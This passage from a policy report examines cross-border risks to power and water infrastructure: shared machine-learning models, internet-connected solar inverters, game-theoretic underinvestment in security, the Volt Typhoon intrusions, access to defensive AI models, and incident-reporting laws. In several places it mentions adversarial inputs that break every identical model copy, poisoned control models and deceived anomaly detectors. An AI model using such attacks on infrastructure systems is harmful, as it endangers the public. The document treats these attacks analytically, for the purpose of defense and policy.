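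No shared machine-learning model is publicly known to have caused an outage in several countries. A bad model update could spread as widely as CrowdStrike's faulty update without causing the crashes that made that fault obvious. An attacker who finds an input that makes one copy of a model produce a wrong output can also use it against every identical copy. Using different models in different places should help, since no recorded attack in the simulated nuclear control room worked against all four language models. However, staff would then have more products to learn, test and patch.

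### Solar inverters and the undocumented radios

An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current used by the grid. Most modern inverters connect to the internet, so the manufacturer can install updates and, in many cases, change settings or switch the inverters off. A company with customers in thirty countries may therefore be able to reach millions of solar installations from one server.

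In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had taken apart Chinese-made inverters and found communication devices not listed in the product documents. The experts had also found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. These devices could provide a way around the firewalls that utilities install. Reuters attributed the findings to two unnamed people, who would not name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found. Reuters could not determine how many products the experts had examined.

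The US government had not publicly acknowledged the discoveries. The Department of Energy told Reuters only that manufacturers often fail to document what their products can do, and that such functions "may not have malicious intent". The Chinese embassy accused critics of smearing China's achievements. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo" (Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*) and asked for named sources. A radio could be a spying device or a standard part that the maker left in place for customers in another market, and outside engineers cannot check which it is without a model number.

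Nobody disputes that the documented connections exist, so the grid is at risk with or without the hidden radios. Christoph Podewils, who heads the European Solar Manufacturing Council, says in DW's *Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk* (2026) that all inverter companies have "something like a kill switch". His members compete with Chinese manufacturers, but the admission covers them too. A criminal who broke into a German manufacturer's server could do the same harm as a Chinese official who gave an order to a Chinese manufacturer. DW knew of no case of Chinese inverters being used to shut down part of a European grid.

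### How much power could one maker switch off?

Europe had 338 GW of solar capacity at the end of 2024. Podewils's council estimated in 2025 that more than 200 GW of it used Chinese inverters, and DW attributes over 220 GW to a handful of Chinese manufacturers. Figures for single companies are scarcer. According to pv Europe, *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), which the consultancy DNV wrote for the trade association SolarPower Europe, found that more than a dozen Western and non-Western manufacturers each control well over 3 GW.

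Huawei, the largest manufacturer, made 29 per cent of the solar inverters shipped worldwide in 2022. The same share of Europe's solar capacity would be about 98 GW. This is a rough estimate, since one year's global shipments may differ a lot from the inverters installed in Europe.

Installed capacity also overstates how much generation an attacker could shut off. Panels produce nothing at night and seldom all reach their full rating at the same time. Some owners block the manufacturer's connection, and others never connect the inverter to the internet.

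Experts disagree about how many gigawatts would be enough to cause serious trouble. The DNV study puts the threshold for significant consequences at 3 GW, according to Colaluce (2025), while Podewils puts the threshold for major disruption at roughly 10 GW. The lower figure matches the size of Europe's fastest reserves. But the north-western grid lost 5.8 GW in January 2021 and kept almost all its customers supplied, whereas the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed after three groups of generators totalling 2 GW disconnected. Location, timing and voltage conditions evidently matter as much as the number of gigawatts. An attacker with access to inverters could also change how they respond to voltage, or switch them off and on repeatedly, and an estimate in gigawatts doesn't account for either.

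The European Commission confirmed in May 2026 that EU money could no longer pay for Chinese inverters, and Euronews' *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (2026) reports that the Commission kept to its timetable in September. The funding ban doesn't remove inverters that are already installed. Replacing them with European ones would end a foreign government's influence over the manufacturer, but if most owners chose the same European brand, one faulty update could still switch off all of that brand's inverters.

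## Why do states and operators protect too little and share too little?

A grid company that secures its control systems pays the full cost, but its neighbours get part of the benefit because disruption is less likely to spread to them. The company also remains exposed to any neighbour that has spent nothing. Both problems reduce its incentive to spend, and when the neighbour is abroad, neither government can order both companies to act.

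### Two neighbours and a shared risk

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) presents a small model of this problem, with airline baggage as the main example. An airline can screen every bag it checks in and still load a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline, as happened in the Lockerbie bombing of 1988.

Suppose two grid companies on either side of a border each decide whether to protect their control networks. An attack causes a loss L. An unprotected company has a chance p of suffering the loss through its own network, and an unprotected neighbour passes the loss on with a chance q. Protection costs c and stops every attack through the company's own network, but none that arrives through the neighbour's. The cost to one company is then

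| | Neighbour protects | Neighbour does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company protects | c | c + qL |
| Company does not | pL | pL + (1 − p)qL |

The factor 1 − p appears because the model counts the loss only once, however many attacks succeed. With L at 100, p at 0.2 and q at 0.3, the results for two prices of protection are

| | Neighbour protects | Neighbour does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company protects, at a price of 17 | 17 | 47 |
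| Company protects, at a price of 25 | 25 | 55 |
| Company does not protect | 20 | 44 |

(Here q is the overall chance of a loss arriving through the neighbour. It can exceed p if intruders often use the neighbour only as a way through.)

If protection costs 17, each company does best by copying the other. When its neighbour is protected, a company pays 17 if it protects itself and 20 if it doesn't. When its neighbour is unprotected, it saves 3 by doing nothing. There are therefore two stable outcomes: both companies protect and pay 17 each, or neither does and they pay 44 each. Each company lacks assurance that the other will protect. If both had good evidence of this, such as a joint inspection, neither would need a subsidy or a threat.

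If protection costs 25, each company saves money by going without it, whether or not its neighbour is protected. Both therefore pay 44 when they could have paid 25. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to protect won't solve it because each company saves 5 by breaking the promise while the other keeps it. Someone has to enforce the agreement or pay for it. A fine or subsidy above 5 would keep two protected companies protected, but it would take more than 11 to make a company protect itself if its neighbour is unprotected.

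Liability could also work in theory. If a company had to pay for losses it passed on, staying unprotected would cost it up to (p + q)L, or 50, so it would spend 25 on protection. Kunreuther and Heal point out that proving where a loss began is slow and expensive. After Lockerbie, forensic experts needed many months to trace the bag. But courts would not have to trace every loss. In this example, a company with a protected neighbour would pay 25 for protection if it expected to be held liable for more than one in six of the losses it passed on.

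Larger groups can be harder to protect. A bomb destroys one aircraft, but a virus can spread to every computer on a network, and in that version of the model the most a company would pay when none of the others protects is

pL(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹

where n is the number of companies. A computer must be infected before it can infect others, so q cannot exceed p here. With q at 0.1, a company would pay up to 18 if it had one unprotected neighbour, 7.7 if it had nine and 0.11 if it had 49.

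A group can escape underinvestment if enough members commit to protection first. At a price of 17, eight of ten companies would have to commit before the last two found it worthwhile. Fewer may be enough when the companies differ, a case that *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) analyses. If one large transmission company creates nearly all the risk to its neighbours, its decision alone could change theirs. In their later general model, Heal and Kunreuther show that the smallest group able to bring everyone else in is also the cheapest to recruit.

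Operators rarely know p or q even roughly, and attackers do not choose targets at random. The simple model also leaves out the possibility that one company's protection leads intruders to attack a neighbour instead, in which case its spending harms that neighbour. The model is more useful for working out what kind of help a group needs than for setting a budget.

### Weakest links and best shots

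Shared defences also differ in how individual efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished cases where the lowest contribution determines the result from those where the highest does. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the idea to computer systems, along with the more familiar case in which efforts add up. Each party weighs

P(F) × v − c × x

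where x is its own effort, c the cost per unit, v the value it gets from a working system, and P the chance that the system works. F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of everyone's efforts.

Suppose three companies would choose spending levels of 10, 6 and 2 if each had to rely on itself.

| How efforts combine | Company A | Company B | Company C | Shared level of protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
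| Total effort (sum) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Weakest link (minimum) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Best shot (maximum) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

When security depends on the weakest link, A and B gain nothing by spending more than C. Equal spending at a lower level is also stable, so 2 is the best they can expect. Adding members with varied costs makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone very reluctant to spend.

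The security of a synchronous grid depends partly on total effort and partly on the weakest link. Reserves are a total effort because they add up across countries. Protection settings are closer to a weakest link, since in 2006 the wind farms that disconnected early deepened the shortage for everyone. But operators follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to withstand the loss of any single component, so one badly defended substation is seldom enough to bring down its neighbours.

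Fixing shared software is mostly a best-shot problem. One team that finds a flaw and writes a good patch helps every customer in every country, though each owner still has to install it. Similarly, one utility that recognises a new attack can alert thousands of others. In Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, participants free rode least in weakest-link games and most in best-shot games. A town with two public works employees can reasonably leave detection to others, as long as whoever detects the attack tells the town.

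The remedies also differ. Varian finds that when security depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, the party able to prevent failures most cheaply should pay for all the damage. When security depends on the weakest link, making one company compensate another in full fails, because the compensated company then has no reason to spend on protection, and its neglect cancels everyone else's work. In that case, the law has to set a standard of care and make only those who fall below it pay.

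### Why victims say so little

Liability can push a company to protect itself better, but it can also discourage the company from sharing what it knows about attacks. A utility that describes how an intruder got in may provide evidence for a lawsuit against itself. It may also lose customers, alarm its lenders and show other attackers where it is weak. Suppose a detailed warning costs the utility $5 million and saves each of 20 other utilities $1 million. The others save $20 million in total, but the utility that issues the warning gets none of it.

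On 29 November 2026, JERA, Japan's largest power generator, disclosed an intrusion. *Japan's JERA power company says it was hacked* (Martin, 2026) reports that JERA's notice said an outsider had accessed "a total of 428 items" without explaining what an item was. A second notice a day later said the data might include email addresses and information about business partners. JERA had not confirmed whether the intruder had seen anything that could affect the electricity supply. The notices were fairly prompt, and the company may not have known more, but another power company could not use them to check its own network because neither explained how the intruder got in.

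Governments often know more about an attack than the victim does but cannot share what they know. If an intelligence agency learned of the attack by reading the attacker's messages, a detailed warning could prompt the attacker to change its methods. The agency may instead issue a vague warning or brief a few people with security clearances, and a foreign utility's engineers are unlikely to be among them.

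States also keep some flaws secret because they want to use them. Stuxnet relied on four unpublished flaws in Windows. Its makers could not report them without losing the weapon, so they left every other Windows user exposed. The NSA reportedly kept a different Windows flaw to itself for more than five years and told Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the code for exploiting it. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017. Two months later the WannaCry malware used the stolen code to lock more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. The patch was the best defense, but it came late, and many owners still had not installed it.

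The dilemma is harder to resolve for industrial equipment because rival countries often buy the same controllers. A government that reports a flaw to the manufacturer protects its opponent's waterworks as well as its own.

### Volt Typhoon

Some states go further and establish access to a rival's infrastructure before any conflict begins. The best-documented case is Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a group that it and the US government link to the Chinese state. Microsoft and agencies from five countries publicly described the group in May 2023, after finding it in networks in Guam, a US territory with important military bases, and elsewhere in the United States.

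In February 2024, CISA, the NSA, the FBI and their partners reported that the group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. It mostly used stolen passwords and the administrative tools already on the victims' computers rather than malware, so its activity looked like ordinary maintenance. It hid its connections by routing them through hundreds of hijacked home and small-office routers.

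The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to move from office networks into OT and disrupt it during a crisis or war, partly because many of its victims had little value for ordinary spying. Canada's cyber agency judged that the direct threat to Canada was lower, but expected that disruption in the United States would probably affect Canada too because the two countries' infrastructure is closely connected.

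In November 2023, the FBI called the general manager of a small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, to say that intruders were in its network. According to Dragos, which helped with the response, the intruders had been there for more than 300 days and had taken information about how the utility ran its equipment and how its grid was laid out. Dragos published the case in March 2025, about 16 months after the call. Similar utilities could have learned from the details much earlier.

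China denies responsibility, and a Chinese government cybersecurity centre published reports in 2024 calling Volt Typhoon an American invention. The *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources on the American side, reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a private meeting in Geneva and linked them to American support for Taiwan. Nobody has reported a power cut or a loss of water from these intrusions, so the group's purpose remains a well-supported inference.

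The United States has probably done something similar. In June 2019 the *New York Times* reported, again citing unnamed officials, that American forces had placed malicious code in Russia's power grid as a warning. President Trump called the story untrue. A state with hidden access has little interest in helping others find it, and its protests about a rival's access are less persuasive.

### Why doubt about the attacker weakens deterrence

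A threat to retaliate works only if attacking makes punishment much more likely than holding back does. The expected cost of attacking is

penalty × (chance of punishment after attacking − chance of punishment anyway)

Suppose a state would gain 10 from an attack and the penalty is 50. If its chance of being punished is 60 per cent when it attacks and 10 per cent when it does not, attacking raises its expected penalty by 25, which is more than it gains, so it should hold back. If other groups can imitate its methods, its chance of being punished for attacks it had nothing to do with may rise to 45 per cent. Attacking then raises its expected penalty by only 7.5, which is less than it gains.

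Iran was in roughly this position after the water attacks of July 2026. The attacks took little skill, and by early December the US government had still not formally attributed them. Such delays weaken deterrence further, because a punishment that comes years later does little to stop the next attack. In 2020, American prosecutors charged Russian officers over the Ukrainian blackouts, nearly five years after the first one.

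Identifying an attacker is not always enough to stop it. Several governments agreed on who was behind Volt Typhoon, and in January 2024 the FBI announced that it had removed the group's malware from hijacked routers. Later that year, security researchers reported that the group was rebuilding its network. States also find it hard to severely punish an intrusion that has caused no damage, partly because it resembles the spying that most of them practise and tolerate.

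### When a faulty model looks like an attack

Learned components add to this doubt because some of their ordinary failures look like sabotage. A dosing model that has drifted and one that an intruder has poisoned may produce the same wrong dose. Suppose a country's utilities see 50 unexplained model failures a year and two attacks that look just like them. About 4 per cent of these events are attacks. If a crisis makes attacks ten times as common, the share rises to 29 per cent, so an official who assumes every such event is an attack would still be wrong most of the time. Engineers can also make the opposite error and help an attacker by blaming drift and ending their investigation.

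If a foreign supplier hosts the model, most of the records that could distinguish the two are on the supplier's computers. The supplier has the same legal and commercial reasons as the utility to stay silent, and its government may restrict what it can share.

Evidence of an attacker's use of AI can be abroad too. If Gambit had not happened to recover the Monterrey intruder's files, Mexican investigators would have needed records from two American AI companies, and would have had to rely on American law if the companies refused to hand them over.

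### Who can use the strongest defensive models?

A model that is good at finding flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, so its developer has to choose who can use it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. They found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including some in power and water, but did not name them. It also said that nobody had yet built safeguards good enough for a general release.

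Ten days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone the next day. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that the EU, which had been offered Mythos only days before, lost it. On 26 June Washington restored access for a select group of American companies and agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the order.

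Some early testers of Anthropic's Mythos, including Dragos and Cisco, never lost access to the preview version, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had no access, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (Euronews, 2026) reports that ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, three months after the first selected partners. By then a newer version existed, but ENISA could not use it, according to *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (Nieuws.nl, 2026).

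The foreign users known by early December 2026 are mostly governments and suppliers.

| Organisation | Access | How firm is the evidence? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ENISA (EU) | Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Confirmed by an EU spokesman |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Mythos Preview and OpenAI models, for evaluation | Published test results |
| Hitachi (Japan) | Mythos Preview; OpenAI's cyber models planned | The company's announcements |
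| Five Eyes countries, NATO, Samsung and SK | Mythos | Unnamed sources |
| Electricity and water utilities outside the US | Unknown | No utility publicly named |

The EU spokesman's statement appears in The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The weakest entry is the row covering the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries and others, which comes from a headline relayed by Latent Space's *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* (2026). Hitachi (2026) is using Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in the software it builds for infrastructure, including energy. Utilities in several countries could therefore benefit without using the model themselves.

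American utilities have a clearer route to AI security tools. An executive order of 2 June told federal agencies to help local utilities get them, and it set up a channel between infrastructure operators, the government and AI companies, S&P Global reports. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced on 30 November that verified public-sector security teams in the United States could use Mythos 5.2.

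Caution is reasonable because Mythos could help an intruder as much as a defender. Washington also worried that one partner, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company, was too close to China, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. But nationality is a crude test of trustworthiness, and the June order shut out allied defenders along with everyone else. Chatham House argues that such restrictions weaken the cooperation needed in a shared crisis. It also mentions reports that Anthropic's engineers help the NSA use Mythos in operations against adversaries. Foreign governments may therefore wonder whether American agencies will report every flaw the model finds.

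A delay matters because the defenders' lead is short. Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have models of similar ability within 6 to 12 months, so a three-month wait uses up a quarter to a half of that time. Varian's model also covers attackers, who give up when their cost of effort, relative to what they could gain, is higher than the defender's cost relative to what it could lose. Halving both sides' costs therefore changes nothing, but if AI halves only the attacker's, a defender who was winning with little effort may have to commit everything it has.

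Unequal access does less harm when a flaw is in a widely sold product, because one good team can find it and the manufacturer can send the patch everywhere. It does more harm when the weakness is a foreign utility's own, such as a badly configured gateway that no outside team will examine. In October, Anthropic (2026) began a programme that offers models, on-site engineers and threat research to those who defend OT. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*, lists Hitachi and CrowdStrike among the partners and quotes the phrase "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix". That phrase fits the water systems attacked in July, whose owners needed to visit the pump station to find and disconnect a forgotten modem.

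## What do laws, norms and shared channels require, and where do they stop?

Suppose an American company runs a machine-learning model that decides when large batteries in Germany, Italy and Switzerland charge and discharge. The company hosts the model on its own servers and has its European head office in Belgium. One winter evening, while the batteries are supplying a total of 1,200 MW, the company installs a new version of the model. A mistake in it makes the batteries start drawing a total of 1,200 MW instead, so within seconds the grid is 2,400 MW short. Europe's reserves can cover that, but the power takes new routes through the Alps, several lines overload and switch off, and 300,000 customers across the three countries lose electricity for an hour.

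Grid operators have clear powers to stop the disturbance. The EU regulation that sets the N-1 rule also requires each operator to bring its network back within limits and to warn the neighbouring operators its problem could affect. Operators can order that batteries on their own networks stop charging, or can disconnect them. Switzerland is not in the EU, but its grid operator, Swissgrid, accepted common technical rules in a 2019 contract with the other operators of continental Europe.

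None of this gives an operator authority over the American company's software, even if the same faulty version is due to reach batteries in Spain and Poland the next morning.

### Europe's reporting deadlines

The EU's main law on reporting such events is NIS2, a 2022 cybersecurity directive that each member country must write into its own law. It covers medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, transport and water. Its definition of an incident includes anything that compromises the availability of a service provided through computer networks, so a mistake can count as well as an attack.

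A battery company must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. The early warning must state whether the company suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. In Germany the reports go to the Federal Office for Information Security, and in Italy to the National Cybersecurity Agency. The authorities then inform the other EU countries involved and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

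Companies with fewer than 50 employees and a turnover of up to €10 million are usually exempt. A dozen people can run a large battery, so some owners might not have to report anything.

NIS2 lets authorities give the companies it does cover binding instructions, with deadlines, for remedying an incident. The maximum fine for the most important organisations is at least €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But a company that hosts software for customers across the EU answers mainly to the country where it has its main European establishment, so Germany and Italy would have to ask Belgium to instruct the American company.

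If the company had sold the model for customers to run themselves, NIS2 might not apply to the company. The Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to report severe security incidents since September 2026, but an accidental mistake in a model may not count as one.

EU countries were also slow to put NIS2 into national law. The deadline was October 2024, and in May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 that they had not fully done so.

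The Critical Entities Resilience Directive, which the EU adopted at the same time, covers floods, accidents, sabotage and other mainly physical threats, and leaves cybersecurity to NIS2. It also requires a first incident report within 24 hours. It would affect the battery case mainly indirectly, because any organisation that a country names as critical comes under NIS2 regardless of size. Countries had until 17 July 2026 to name these organisations. Their main duties under the directive begin ten months after the government notifies them, which for many means mid-2027.

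The EU's 2024 network code on cybersecurity for cross-border electricity flows sets a much shorter deadline for reporting attacks. Electricity companies whose failure could seriously affect those flows must report a serious cyberattack within four hours of recognising that it is reportable. The authority that receives the report then has 24 hours to pass it to its counterparts in other EU countries. If the attack causes an electricity crisis in more than one country, the authorities set up a joint crisis group. The EU is phasing in the code over several years, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works.

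The code defines a cyberattack as malicious, so the four-hour deadline would not apply to the faulty update. Similarly, since April 2025 Swiss law has required operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks within 24 hours, but not honest mistakes.

This distinction is awkward because a company may need days to determine whether someone tampered with its model. Until then, it can reasonably argue that it has not recognised a reportable attack, and it has legal and commercial reasons to stay silent. A better rule would start the reporting deadline when the batteries malfunction and let the company add the cause later, as NIS2 does.

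### Would the AI Act cover the model?

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Developers must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep records, allow for human oversight and protect the model against poisoning and evasion.

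These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier moved the date for infrastructure to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). For AI built into products covered by their own EU safety laws, such as pressure equipment, the date is 2 August 2028. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* explains that negotiators wanted the necessary technical standards and support to be ready first.

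The Act's definition of a safety component matters more than the delay. Lewis Silkin notes that not every AI system in these sectors is high-risk. The Act's introduction describes a safety component as something that directly protects infrastructure, people or property but is not needed for the system to function, such as a system that monitors water pressure. A model that decides when to charge batteries would probably not qualify because it has a different purpose, even though its failure blacked out 300,000 customers. The introduction also excludes components intended only for cybersecurity, which would rule out many of the anomaly detectors that researchers have learned to deceive.

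If the model did qualify, the developer would have to report a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. Lawyers could dispute whether an hour without electricity is irreversible. Authorities could order the developer to correct the model or withdraw it from the market, which is closer to what the grid operators need than any legal power over batteries.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter as the postponed part. Section 1 sets the rules for deciding what is high-risk, so the two-day reporting requirement will not apply to any system before December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly. The Act also requires high-risk infrastructure systems to be registered in national registers, so a German official could not look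 up which Italian batteries use the same model.

### North America's grid standards and the gap in water

In North America, NERC writes the binding rules for the grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States, and most Canadian provinces have adopted them, some with changes. In 2019, NERC fined one company $10 million for 127 violations of its security standards. NERC did not name the company, but press reports identified it as Duke Energy.

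The standards apply to equipment whose failure or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. The controller of a large battery could meet this test, but a model that forecasts tomorrow's demand would not, even if its forecast were badly wrong. NERC divides the systems into high, medium and low impact. A control centre that directs at least 1,500 MW of generation is medium or high impact. The centre running the imagined batteries directs 1,200 MW, so it would probably be low impact and face much lighter requirements.

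The standards do not treat machine learning differently from other software. For medium- and high-impact systems, owners have to authorise changes and check that an update came from its supplier. New model weights would presumably count as a change, but checking the source would not catch the faulty update, because it did come from its supplier. Owners of high-impact systems also have to test changes first, but the test only has to check whether a change weakens the system's security controls. A model could pass that test and still charge the batteries at the wrong time.

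Companies must report an attack within an hour of determining that it meets NERC's criteria. For years the criteria were so narrow that few incidents met them. NERC recorded no reportable cyber incidents in 2016, while the federal team that handled industrial cases responded to 59 in the energy sector. In 2018 FERC ordered NERC to widen the definition, which now includes attempts. The rule still doesn't cover accidental failures unless they look suspicious, but the US Department of Energy requires a separate report within an hour when a utility suddenly loses 300 MW or more of demand for over 15 minutes. If each of the 300,000 customers was using 1.5 kilowatts, the loss would be 450 MW, and a single American utility that lost that much would have to report it whatever the cause.

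Regional coordinators, like European operators, can order grid companies to act. The US energy secretary can issue emergency orders once the president declares a grid security emergency, but the law limits such emergencies to attacks and electromagnetic disturbances such as solar storms, so a faulty model update would not qualify.

American water utilities have nothing comparable to NERC's standards. A 2018 federal law requires those serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to their computer systems, to write an emergency plan, and to certify to EPA that they have done both. They do not have to send EPA the plan or meet any particular level of security. The law does not cover Braham, the Minnesota city whose pump stopped in July 2026, because it has only 1,700 residents.

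EPA tried to go further in March 2023 by telling states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Three states and two water industry associations challenged the order in court, which suspended it that July. EPA withdrew it in October.

### America's unfinished reporting law

Congress passed a general reporting law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), in 2022, but its main duties don't take effect until CISA issues a final rule. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA missed its October 2025 deadline and didn't send the rule to the White House until 1 October 2026. It was still there on 10 November. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, although other laws require some utilities to report elsewhere.

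Once the rule is in force, infrastructure companies will have 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* reports that the proposed version would cover 316,244 organisations in 16 sectors. The final version may cover fewer, since many commenters wanted a narrower rule. It may also not apply to the faulty update, because the underlying law concerns harm done to systems "without lawful authority", and the company was entitled to update its own model.

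Voluntary sharing depends on a separate law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, also abbreviated to CISA. It gives companies limited protection from lawsuits and competition law when they share information about threats with the government or each other. The American Public Power Association notes that this protection also covers publicly owned electricity utilities. JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data* notes that the law does not require anyone to report anything.

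Congress let the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lapse on 30 September 2025, revived it six weeks later, and let it lapse again for several days after 30 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*, 2026). The latest extension runs only to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). In November, three dozen business groups, including some that represent infrastructure operators, asked Congress to renew the law for ten years (Geller, *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, 2026).

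Companies can still share warnings without the law, but their lawyers have more reason to object. A utility that wants to set up a system to exchange threat data automatically with neighbouring utilities needs to know that the legal protection will last longer than a few weeks.

### Britain and Australia

Britain's 2018 regulations give operators of essential services 72 hours to report an incident that significantly disrupts the service, whether or not an attack caused it. The maximum fine is £17 million. The usual threshold for covering an electricity generator is 2,000 MW, more than a hundred times the capacity of the plant that hackers reportedly shut down in July 2026. A government bill introduced in November 2025 proposed requiring a first report within 24 hours and placing new duties on important suppliers, including companies that control large amounts of electricity demand remotely.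 As drafted, it would cover the imagined battery company much better than the 2018 regulations do.

Australia requires a report within 12 hours if a cyber incident significantly affects critical infrastructure. The definition of a cyber incident depends on unauthorised access or interference, so it probably excludes a supplier's own mistake. But the government has unusually strong powers to intervene. It can direct a company to act during a serious incident, and since late 2024 this power has also covered accidents and natural disasters. In a cyber incident, it can also send in the Australian Signals Directorate as a last resort.

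The table applies each country's rules as if the event had happened there.

| Rule | First report due | Covers an honest mistake? | Force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIS2 (EU) | 24 hours | Yes | Binding instructions and fines |
| Electricity network code (EU) | 4 hours after recognising a reportable attack | No | Binding, but still being phased in |
| AI Act (EU) | 2 days, from December 2027 | Yes, for high-risk systems | Fines and withdrawal of the product |
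| NERC attack report (US, much of Canada) | 1 hour after determining that it qualifies | Only if it looks suspicious | Fines |
| Energy Department outage report (US) | 1 hour | Yes, above a set size | Binding |
| CIRCIA (US) | 72 hours | Probably not | Not yet in force |
| 2018 regulations (UK) | 72 hours | Yes | Fines |
| Critical infrastructure law (Australia) | 12 hours | Probably not | Fines and government intervention |

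The official AI guidance of December 2025, which agencies from seven countries issued, is missing from the table because it creates no duties.

### The UN norms and the Iran war

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. One is that a state should not carry out or knowingly support cyber activity that breaches its obligations under international law and "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or impairs its service to the public. Others are that states should protect their own infrastructure, help a country whose infrastructure is under attack if it asks, and not knowingly let attackers use their territory.

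On 23 December 2015, the day the UN General Assembly called on all states to follow the norms, intruders caused the first Ukrainian blackout.

The norms are the only instrument here that applies to every country, but nobody can enforce them, and they have gaps. The norm on damage covers only intentional acts, so it does not apply to the faulty battery update. A state that hides in another's grid for years without breaking anything, as China is suspected of doing through Volt Typhoon, can argue that it has not violated that norm either.

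The norm against damaging infrastructure gave American water utilities little visible protection during the 2026 war with Iran. If Iran's armed forces ordered the July attacks, they very probably broke the norm. Its phrase about international law leaves room for attacks that the laws of war permit, so a power station that supplies a military base may be a lawful target, but a pump that serves the people of Braham almost certainly is not. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions specifically protects drinking water installations. Iran and the United States signed the protocol but did not ratify it, though the Red Cross considers that protection binding on all states under customary law.

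However, the United States cannot credibly accuse Iran of breaking the norm until it formally attributes the attacks. Supporters of the norms have a better example from May 2022, when the EU blamed Russia for the attack on Viasat's satellite network and said Russia had acted against expectations that all UN members, including Russia, had set. The norms gave the EU agreed wording for its accusation, though they had not stopped the attack.

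Until 2025, UN work on this subject depended on temporary groups. In July 2025 all member states agreed to replace them with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism. It meets every year and holds a review conference every five years. It has two working groups, one on specific threats, including those to critical infrastructure, and one on helping countries build their defences. It decides by consensus, so any country can block a new commitment, and it does not investigate incidents or judge who was responsible.

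A more practical result of these talks is a directory of official contacts, which the UN opened in May 2024 and more than a hundred countries have joined. An Italian official could use it to find the right person in a country that Italy rarely deals with, but that person would not be obliged to act.

### The American-Chinese channel

The newest diplomatic channel is an alert system for AI incidents, which the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept the dispute over chip exports out of it. Within a week, President Trump and President Xi had agreed to the system at a summit in Washington.

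*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' published versions, which are very short and match closely. Both set up a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American version uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese version uses "AI". Neither mentions power grids or water.

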